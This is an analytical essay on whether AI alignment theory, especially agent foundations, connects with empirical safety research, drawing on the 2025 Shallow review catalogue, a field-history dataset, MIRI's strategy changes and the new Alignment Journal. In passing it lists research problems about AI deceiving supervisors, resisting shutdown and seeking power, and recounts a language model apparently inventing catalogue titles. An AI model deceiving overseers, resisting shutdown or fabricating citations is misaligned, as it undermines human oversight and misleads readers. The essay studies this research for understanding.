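Arb Research collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, along with all papers by about 120 safety researchers. It also added all Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong posts about AI, several other people's link collections, conference pages and a year of Twitter. This produced about 3,300 candidate links. A language model filtered them and suggested an agenda for each, and the reviewers then went through the results by hand.

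This source includes forum posts, so it covers agent foundations better than the databases of formal papers do. Narrow theory makes up 3.9 percent of the listed outputs, whereas agent foundations made up 1.2 and 1.7 percent in the two counts of conference papers. The categories don't match exactly, but one would expect a gap in this direction if theorists publish mostly on forums.

The reviewers will still have missed some theory. A paper that proves a theorem about games or computability may contain none of the three search phrases, and the reviewers would then find it only if they were following its author or someone had posted about it. They also acknowledge that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that is ready to be written up as a paper. Early attempts to define a concept often aren't ready for that. The reviewers used only public information and describe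 themselves as non-specialists in almost everything they cover.

The team asked ten friends in AI safety to review the whole draft, about 80 pages long, and then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. The people thanked for their help include both theorists, such as Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, and experimenters, such as Neel Nanda and Owain Evans, so the catalogue doesn't rely on one group to describe the other's work.

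### What moved between editions

The 2024 edition divided much of the field into research on controlling AI and research on understanding it. In 2025 Arb Research replaced this with a division between black-box work, which studies or changes a model's behaviour, and white-box work, which examines its internal workings. Theory has a separate top-level heading, as do evaluations, systems that are safe by construction, using AI to solve alignment, and problems involving many agents.

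The reviewers also made the agendas "less charisma-based", meaning they grouped work more by type of solution. Alex Altair had an entry in 2024, "Altair agent foundations", but in 2025 he was one of eight people named under a general entry for agent foundations. A reader who counted entries would see a loss for theory, even though Altair was still working and the 2025 edition lists two of his posts.

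The heading for multi-agent problems, new in 2025, includes an agenda called "Theory for aligning multiple AIs". Its researchers use game theory to predict how groups of AI systems will behave. This is theoretical work by most definitions, but the agenda's 12 outputs aren't counted in the theory total. The entry on the geometry of models' internal representations, which includes the belief-state research described earlier, is also new but is listed under interpretability.

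Such decisions are unavoidable, and the team warns that the taxonomy is specific to one year. But because of these decisions, a change in the size of the "Theory" heading may not reflect a change in the amount of theory.

### How much of the list is theory

The 2025 catalogue contains 74 agendas, excluding the separate entries for AI companies. The outputs that Arb Research lists under each agenda add up to 772.

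| Area | Agendas | Listed outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow theory | 4 | 30 | 3.9% |
| Other theory | 5 | 35 | 4.5% |
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 28.8% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26.2% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 23.7% |
| Multi-agent problems | 6 | 62 | 8.0% |
| Using AI to solve alignment | 5 | 25 | 3.2% |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 1.7% |

Wide theory therefore has 65 outputs, or 8.4 percent. Sparse coding, a single interpretability agenda that breaks a network's activity into recognisable features, has 44, more than the four agendas of narrow theory combined.

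The share for wide theory depends on what the reviewers counted as part of it, but theory is a small part of the catalogue under every definition considered here. Adding the two interpretability agendas that rest on mathematical theories, developmental interpretability and representation geometry, would raise the total from 65 papers to 92. Also adding the theory of multiple AIs would raise it to 104, or 13.5 percent of the catalogue. Removing the three cryptography papers from the original 65 would leave 62, or 8.0 percent.

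The total of 772 is the number of listings, not of separate works. The same paper can appear under several agendas, and a few appear twice under one. The amount of work each listing represents also varies greatly. Under agent foundations, a proof about reflective oracles and Altair's report on a fellowship programme each count as one output. A LessWrong page that collects posts on infra-Bayesianism counts as a single output of the learning-theoretic agenda, however many posts it contains. Entries that aren't individual pieces of research also appear outside theory, such as a funder's request for proposals in the list for capability evaluations.

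### How many people work on it

Arb Research estimates the number of full-time equivalent staff for most agendas, usually as a wide range. Seven of the nine theory agendas have ranges that go up to 10, and the learning-theoretic agenda has an estimate of three. The estimates for these eight agendas add up to between 14 and 73 full-time equivalent staff, compared with between 384 and 934 for the 14 interpretability agendas.

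There is no estimate of how many people work on agent foundations itself. Even if 50 people worked on it full time, the highest total for theory would be 123, less than a third of the lowest total for interpretability.

Both totals are rough, because the lower one assumes that every agenda is at the bottom of its range and the higher one assumes that every agenda is at the top. They may also include some interpretability staff more than once. The entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability list the same ten names and give the same estimate of 30 to 60 people, which suggests that someone copied these details from one entry to the other. Removing one of the two estimates lowers the totals to 354 and 874.

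On these figures, interpretability has at least five times as many staff as theory, and probably far more, but only about three times as many listed outputs. The eight theory agendas with staff estimates have 55 outputs, or between 0.8 and 3.9 per person, compared with between 0.2 and 0.5 for interpretability. This may not mean that theorists are more productive, since a forum post usually takes less work than a large experiment. The reviewers' method also favours small agendas, because in about two hours per entry they could list most of what a handful of theorists had written but only a selection from a field of several hundred people.

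### Why output counts don't measure influence

The reviewers catalogued outputs that they found and thought relevant, whether or not anyone else had read or used them. The count of 30 works of narrow theory therefore doesn't show whether experimenters relied on any of them or had even heard of them.

Output counts don't even measure effort well. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, but its two entries, for work during and after initial training, list only 18 outputs in total. Much of this work goes into products and never becomes a paper. Judged by outputs alone, theory would look more than three times as large as iterative alignment.

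The one-year window is another difficulty, because theoretical ideas can take years to reach experimenters. The 2019 paper on learned optimisation influenced experiments in 2021, 2022 and 2025, but it would count as an output in a Shallow review only if the reviewers made an exception. They make a few, such as the 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues in the 2025 list.

### Do theorists and experimenters work on the same problems?

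The 2025 catalogue does connect agendas directly in one way, by tagging them with problems from a common list. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) describes 13 problems that alignment research might address, taken from a list David "davidad" Dalrymple published in 2023, and gives the number of agendas tagged with each. The reviewers tagged an agenda with a problem if they thought the agenda's success would help with that problem.

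Sorting the tags by area gives the following results for five of the 13 problems.

| Problem | Narrow theory | Other theory | Black-box safety | Interpretability | Evaluations | Other areas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Corrigibility is unnatural for an agent with a goal | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Goals generalise wrongly to new situations | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 29 |
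| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 26 |
| Different final goals lead to similar subgoals, such as self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Theory and the other areas seem to share an interest in the specification of values. Eight of the 59 agendas with tags are in theory, so theory would have about three of the 24 tags for this problem if the reviewers had assigned them without regard to area, and it does have three. Corrigibility looks like a theorists' problem, because theory has four of the six tags when the same reasoning would give it about one. No agenda in black-box safety, interpretability or evaluations has a tag for corrigibility.

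Both results are somewhat misleading. Two of the four theoretical agendas with a corrigibility tag come under the heading "Corrigibility", so their tags mostly repeat the heading. The table also understates the overlap on corrigibility, because experimenters study whether models resist being shut down and the tags don't reflect this. Arb Research lists "Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models", by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, under both red-teaming and miscellaneous evaluations. The red-teaming agenda has tags only for other problems, and the miscellaneous evaluations have none. Another 14 agendas also have no tags, including control and both kinds of iterative alignment.

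The shared tag probably overstates the overlap on values. The three theoretical agendas with that tag are agent foundations, tiling agents and the learning-theoretic agenda. The reviewers also classed agendas by how difficult a version of alignment they are meant to deal with. They put all three in the worst case, in which AI systems commonly seek power and can deceive their trainers at the first attempt. They put none of the 15 black-box and interpretability agendas with the same tag in the worst case. Nine are in the average case, four are in a pessimistic case between average and worst, and two were not given a single case. An experimenter who expects training to go fairly well and a theorist who expects a deceptive superintelligence may both work on values but need different things from a solution.

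The third row is better evidence of a shared problem. Of the agendas concerned with how goals generalise, three of the ten in interpretability and four of the five in theory also prepare for the worst case. The citation history is further evidence of a shared problem, since the clearest line from theory to deep learning experiments concerns systems that learn the wrong goal.

### A shared problem and a shared result

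Even when two agendas do address the same problem, that link is weaker than any of the three grades of citation. Suppose that Kosoy defines mathematically what it means for an AI to be aligned with a person, while a company writes down in plain English how its chatbot should behave and trains the chatbot to follow the document. Both projects have a tag for the specification of values. But neither project's work would change if the other failed, and neither team has to know that the other exists.

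If the two projects shared a result, one would depend on the other. For example, if the company used Kosoy's definition to decide whether its chatbot had passed a test, an error in the definition would make the test unreliable. Readers can't tell this case from the previous one by looking at the tags.

The reviews also describe experimental work in theorists' terms. For example, some researchers build tools to find the training examples behind a factual error. Their agenda has a tag for the fragility of human values, though they may never have thought of their work as a response to that problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety calls the list of such problems "noncanonical" and attributes it to one view of the field, the "orthodox" one.

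In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Altair rejected a tag that connected his agenda with negotiations over values between people and a superintelligence. He added that he wanted to understand most of the problems on the list through formalisation, not "solve" them, so that other researchers could solve, postpone or avoid them. The 2025 entry for agent foundations doesn't have the disputed tag. His description also implies a link that the tags don't record, in which theorists clarify a problem and someone else solves it. Arb Research similarly defines mathematical and philosophical approaches as work that provides concepts for the other approaches.

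### Cross-references and repeated papers

The reviewers' "see also" notes are a more specific sign of which agendas they consider related. Four of the nine theory agendas refer to work in black-box safety or interpretability:

- asymptotic guarantees and the formal study of powerful systems' behaviour both refer to control;
- heuristic explanations refers to the problem of finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal;
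- natural abstractions refers to causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a network implements a particular algorithm.

In the other direction, three of the 51 agendas in black-box safety, interpretability and evaluations refer to a theory agenda. The agenda on reinforcement-learning safety refers to the one on the formal study of behaviour, the agenda on extracting hidden knowledge refers to the one on heuristic explanations, and the agenda on representation geometry refers to the one on natural abstractions.

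Natural abstractions is the only part of narrow theory with such a connection. Agent foundations, tiling agents and the learning-theoretic agenda have none in either direction, although agent foundations refers to one of the multi-agent agendas. The reviewers chose cross-references they thought a reader might want to look up, so a missing one is weak evidence that no connection exists. But the pattern matches the three reference lists examined earlier.

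One experimental agenda, "model psychopathology", is explicitly meant to help theorists. Its researchers collect strange behaviour in language models, such as learning that A is B but being unable to infer that B is A. The reviewers call these phenomena "vital data for theory" and compare them with the brain disorders that cognitive scientists study to understand normal minds. The theory they have in mind would explain how language models think and generalise, which is quite different from studying idealised agents. The entry doesn't cross-reference any of the nine theory agendas.

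If theory and experiment formed a single literature, the same papers should also appear under both kinds of heading. At least three of the 65 theory outputs appear elsewhere in the catalogue: Geoffrey Irving's post on avoiding systematic human errors when people supervise AI, the safety case for debate, and beren's post on self-improving AI. All three are about overseeing AI systems, and only beren's post is in narrow theory.

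Few works appear in more than one part of the catalogue. Three of the 65 theory outputs also appear outside theory, and at least 11 of the 202 interpretability outputs also appear outside interpretability, about 5 percent in each case. The small number of repeated papers therefore doesn't prove that theory is isolated, because the same reasoning would imply that interpretability is isolated too. It is more likely that the reviewers usually listed each paper only once.

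### Errors in the catalogue

The most serious known mistake was in the entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment. A commenter who appeared to speak for the company reported that the titles of all three listed outputs, including "Learning Representations of Alignment", were invented. The links went to real work by AE Studio with different titles. The entry also included a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which had a placeholder web address and seemed not to exist.

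The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. The reviewers had used language models to extract details such as titles, but only for one simple task at a time, and they said they had watched the results closely. They have since corrected the entry, which now lists the three real titles, including "Momentum Point-Perplexity Mechanics in Large Language Models", and no critique.

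Other mistakes remain, including two papers that Arb Research lists with different first authors in different entries. A paper on instructing models to misbehave during training is credited to Nevan Wichers and others under inoculation prompting, but has Said Boulite as first author under synthetic data. A paper on eliciting a model's knowledge without supervision has Jiaxin Wen as first author in one entry and Haotian Jiang in another.

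Such errors matter most to anyone using the catalogue to trace authors, because a wrong name could create a false link between two groups or hide a real one. They have less effect on the totals. AE Studio had three outputs both before and after the correction. Even if seven of the 65 theory outputs did not exist, theory's share would fall only from 8.4 to 7.6 percent.

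## Has theory been absorbed into empirical work or left behind?

Empirical alignment research has outgrown agent foundations without absorbing much of it. The change in relative size is easy to document, but there is little evidence that empirical researchers routinely use theorems about idealised agents, even under another name. A small number of theorists continue to work on agent foundations, mostly outside the institute that named the subject.

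The broadest record of the change is a dataset of the field's history that one researcher released in July 2026. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, influential papers and the founding of organisations. The researcher linked each event to one of 129 actors and one of 18 research directions, and recorded a source and a confidence level. They also counted arXiv papers on 23 directions, some of which are subdivisions of others.

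### A shrinking share of a growing field

The compiler left out grants and other payments and sorted the remaining events into four families. The "foundations and strategy" family fell from 67 percent of events between 2005 and 2013 to 6 percent between 2024 and mid-2026. Technical safety, which includes interpretability, evaluations and control, rose to about 60 percent.

These figures exaggerate the decline of theory. "Foundations and strategy" covers agent foundations and value learning, but also forecasting and macrostrategy, which is broad reasoning about risks to humanity's future. The early period has only nine events, so 67 percent means six, and six events mentioned in the compiler's post would account for the figure. Four are the foundings of macrostrategy institutes, such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Only two concern agent foundations: MIRI's founding, which the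 compiler dates to 2005, and its turn to mathematical research in 2013. MIRI says it began in 2000, took up alignment around 2003 and focused on agent foundations only in 2013. Without the 2005 entry, only one early event would concern agent foundations.

Six percent of the last period's 82 events is about five. The family therefore went from six events in nine years to about five in two and a half years. Its rate rose, but its share fell because everything else grew faster. Agent foundations itself did fade from the record. Its events thin out after 2021, and the last one, MIRI's change of mission in 2024, is an institution's departure rather than a piece of research.

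The compiler warns that the number of events in the dataset reflects how much someone collected, not how much happened. The compiler searched original sources in detail for recent years but relied more on retrospectives for 2005 to 2015. Every event before 2013 is the founding of an organisation, while foundings make up about 28 percent of events in the last period, which also includes papers, laws and evaluations. The compiler took research milestones for 2024 and 2025 from the Shallow reviews. The 2025 edition lists ten works under agent foundations, but the dataset has no event in that direction for the year, so the gap reflects a judgement about what counts as a milestone.

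Other evidence also suggests that theory's share has fallen, but doesn't establish by how much. About 31 percent of the texts in the 2022 text study were in the foundations cluster, whereas narrow theory makes up about 4 percent of the works in the 2025 agenda review. But three quarters of the 2022 texts were forum posts, which tilts that collection towards theory.

### What the arXiv counts add

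The compiler considers publications and money better measures of real activity than events. These are the yearly numbers of arXiv papers for the whole field and two of its directions.

| Year | AI safety as a whole | Mechanistic interpretability | Learning from human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 |
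| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 |

Each column comes from a separate search, so dividing one by another would not give a reliable share. The first column is the most trustworthy because the compiler used phrases specific to safety and counted each paper once. Its count grew almost elevenfold in four years. If theorists had published a steady 30 papers a year, their share of that count would still have fallen from 8.5 percent to 0.8 percent.

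The compiler's post gives no yearly figures for agent foundations. It reports that the direction barely appears before 2024 but still has papers in 2025, and explains that the name is newer than the research. Because the searches match phrases in titles and abstracts, they probably miss earlier papers such as *Logical Induction*, from 2016. Any rise since 2024 could therefore reflect wider use of the name rather than more research. The counts also place singular learning theory, a mathematical programme, under interpretability, so it is counted on the empirical side.

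The grant figures are harder to interpret. Agent foundations has fewer arXiv papers than expected from its grants and the field's average number of papers per dollar. This may not mean the grants were poor value, because the count leaves out forums, where much of the theory appears. Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as expected from its $1.04 million in recorded grants, probably because AI companies pay for much of that research themselves.

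### What absorption would look like

The compiler concludes from the dataset that research directions usually merge into others or become less prominent, and seldom disappear. The compiler gives reward modelling and value learning as the examples of absorption, but classes agent foundations and early macrostrategy as "faded", and so doesn't claim that other research has absorbed agent foundations.

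Two absorbed directions and two faded ones are weak evidence of what usually happens. The test of survival is also lenient, because a direction counts as surviving if papers matching its search terms still appear on arXiv. The compiler lists "value learning" among the search terms that bring in unrelated papers.

Reward modelling is nevertheless a convincing case of absorption. Its last recorded event is the 2017 experiment with pairs of clips by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, but it continued as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The same steps recur: people compare two outputs, a model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the AI to score well by that model. Developers who skipped these steps would get a different chatbot, so they depend on the method whether or not they cite the 2017 paper. Citations to it could even become rarer as the method becomes routine,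 as happened with famous discoveries in physics. The rising count of papers is further evidence, although some of the growth comes from direct preference optimisation, a descendant that the search also covers. It learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

But reward modelling was experimental from the start, so its history shows prosaic alignment joining commercial machine learning and is not evidence of whether experimenters absorb theory. Value learning would be a better comparison, since the compiler groups it with foundations, but the evidence is little more than a lack of events after 2021, plus some later papers.

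Agent foundations mostly produces definitions and theorems, so its absorption into empirical work would leave different traces. If a company used a theorem about self-modifying agents to check whether an AI could safely train its own successor, that would be a use in the strict sense, because the check would be worthless if the theorem were false. A weaker sign would be experimenters framing their questions in theorists' terms without naming the source.

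The ideas traced earlier in deep-learning papers mostly show the weaker kind of absorption. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), one MIRI employee makes the bolder claim that many of the Agent Foundations team's ideas "have become foundational to discussions of agency in the broader AI sphere". This is a personal opinion, and even if it is right, it is about how people discuss agency, not whether they rely on the team's results.

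### Why MIRI gave up most technical research

The compiler suggests that abstract theory stopped convincing donors once language models became central to the field. MIRI itself gives a different reason. In its January strategy update, MIRI (2024) says it focused mainly on a new set of engineering-heavy projects from 2017 to 2020. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". The leadership therefore lost confidence in the engineering programme before the theoretical one.

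A shortage of money doesn't seem to have forced the change. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) dates the first cuts to its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021. It received major donations in both years, and its 2020 spending of $7.7 million was its highest between 2019 and 2023. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and more in 2025, so MIRI as a whole was not winding down.

MIRI's leaders thought most of the field was working on questions unrelated to the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. They had concluded that alignment research, including their own, was too slow to prevent a catastrophe, not that experiments had made theory unnecessary. In 2023, policymakers and the public also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected. The January strategy therefore gave research a lower priority than an international agreement to halt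 progress towards smarter-than-human AI and public communication in support of it.

One person at MIRI dissented in a footnote to the strategy. They wanted to keep a substantial focus on research, hire more empirical researchers, and use the institute's experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that regulators could use. Under that plan, theorists and experimenters would have worked on the same problem in one organisation.

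MIRI, by contrast, stopped supporting agent foundations in 2024. In April it was still supporting several technical programmes, but in June it announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that its work would produce significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funds, before deciding to part ways. A staff member explained in the comments that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member personally thought it was good that the research existed.

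Some alignment research continued at MIRI after the team left, but "much less than before", according to a member of its communications staff who replied to a post by Roko (2024). In June 2026 MIRI's newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), promoted a daily commentary on AI news and a documentary film.

The dataset dates MIRI's change to 2024, but the change took about four years. A search for its effect on citations or co-authorship should start around 2021, when MIRI was already doing less research.

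### Where the theorists went

Abram Demski lost his job with the rest of the team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he explains that people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly as before. He had no grant yet and asked readers for monthly donations. He planned to concentrate on tiling agents, which he describes as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. An AI that designs a more capable successor can't predict everything the successor will do, so it has to judge the successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of the successor's goals.

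Demski also intended to publish more. MIRI had kept much of its research private, and he had come to think this slowed the work by cutting off feedback. He hoped to write more forum posts, hold some research calls in public and perhaps write academic papers. If other former staff did the same, more theory could become public even as the number of paid theorists fell. Experimenters can't cite unpublished work, so this could lead to more citations than another year of private research would have.

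The group did not immediately become a new institute. In 2024, a commenter who was helping its members find a legal and financial home reported that they had not settled on a leader or a common agenda. The commenter expected them to start with an umbrella organisation for individual researchers. Others in the discussion thought independence from MIRI might help, because some donors who disagreed with its politics could still support the mathematics.

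Other theoretical work was already continuing elsewhere. ALTER (2024), an organisation in Israel, reported progress on infra-Bayesianism, including contributions from fellows of the MATS training programme. Vanessa Kosoy, who originated the approach and was once a research associate at MIRI, now directs AI research at ALTER. These moves allowed the agendas to continue, but the theorists went to other theoretical groups or into independent work, not to laboratories that train large models.

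### A journal for both kinds of work

New institutions that could bring the literatures together include Resolution, a nonprofit co-founded by Geoffrey Irving that uses automation to pursue both theoretical and empirical alignment research, and the Alignment Journal, which announced its editors in 2026. The journal's managing editors are Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who helped build the 2020 bibliographic database of safety research.

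The eight senior editors include Kosoy; Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper; Daniel Murfet, who applies singular learning theory to neural networks; and Andrew Saxe, who studies the mathematics of deep learning. Benjamin Van Roy, another editor, leads a reinforcement-learning team at Google DeepMind. Christiano and Irving are among the advisers. The board therefore connects narrow theory with mathematical research on real learning systems. Its links to researchers who test language models for bad behaviour are less obvious.

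The scope has the same slant. A submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. Experiments are welcome if they support or challenge such a claim, and the editors list rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems among the subjects they want. But they will normally reject the following without review:

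- benchmarks and datasets;
- evaluations of what models can do, or tend to do, that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance;
- interpretability findings with no formal claim about what such findings can establish;
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory.

An experiment that looks for the belief states predicted by a theory of ideal observers would probably fit the journal's scope, but a paper showing that a new training technique improves a chatbot's scores probably would not. Much of prosaic alignment falls outside that scope, so the journal is open to experimental work mainly when it bears on theory.

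Alignment Journal could still fix some practical problems. In an early description of its policies, the journal criticises online forums for uneven feedback, because all but the most popular work often goes without expert review. In its first announcement, it promises a venue for foundational work that is hard to evaluate. Authors must post a preprint on arXiv or a similar repository, and accepted papers get a permanent version that others can cite. A theorem that might otherwise have stayed in a forum post would then appear in bibliographic databases. The organisers would also welcome a review comparing definitions of "agent" in conventional research and on the Alignment Forum, and such a review would have to cite both.

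The way the Alignment Journal arranges its contents may affect whether mathematical, empirical and philosophical work end up in one literature. When a reader asked about very abstract philosophy, the journal's organisers said that whether it was in scope was a big question and asked for a list of suitable papers. Riedel has considered a separate section for each kind of work, which might protect a young journal from seeming to lack rigour, but he thinks this would be hard to do well so early. Sections would also make it easier for theorists and experimenters to read only their own part.

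The journal does not appear to have published any theoretical or empirical articles yet. It was still inviting selected authors to submit, with open submissions planned for October 2026. Because its editors select experiments that engage with theory, its future papers will contain many links between the two even if experimenters elsewhere ignore theory, so including those papers in a citation count could be misleading. Better evidence would come from experimental papers published elsewhere that cite the journal's theoretical work, and from how they use it.
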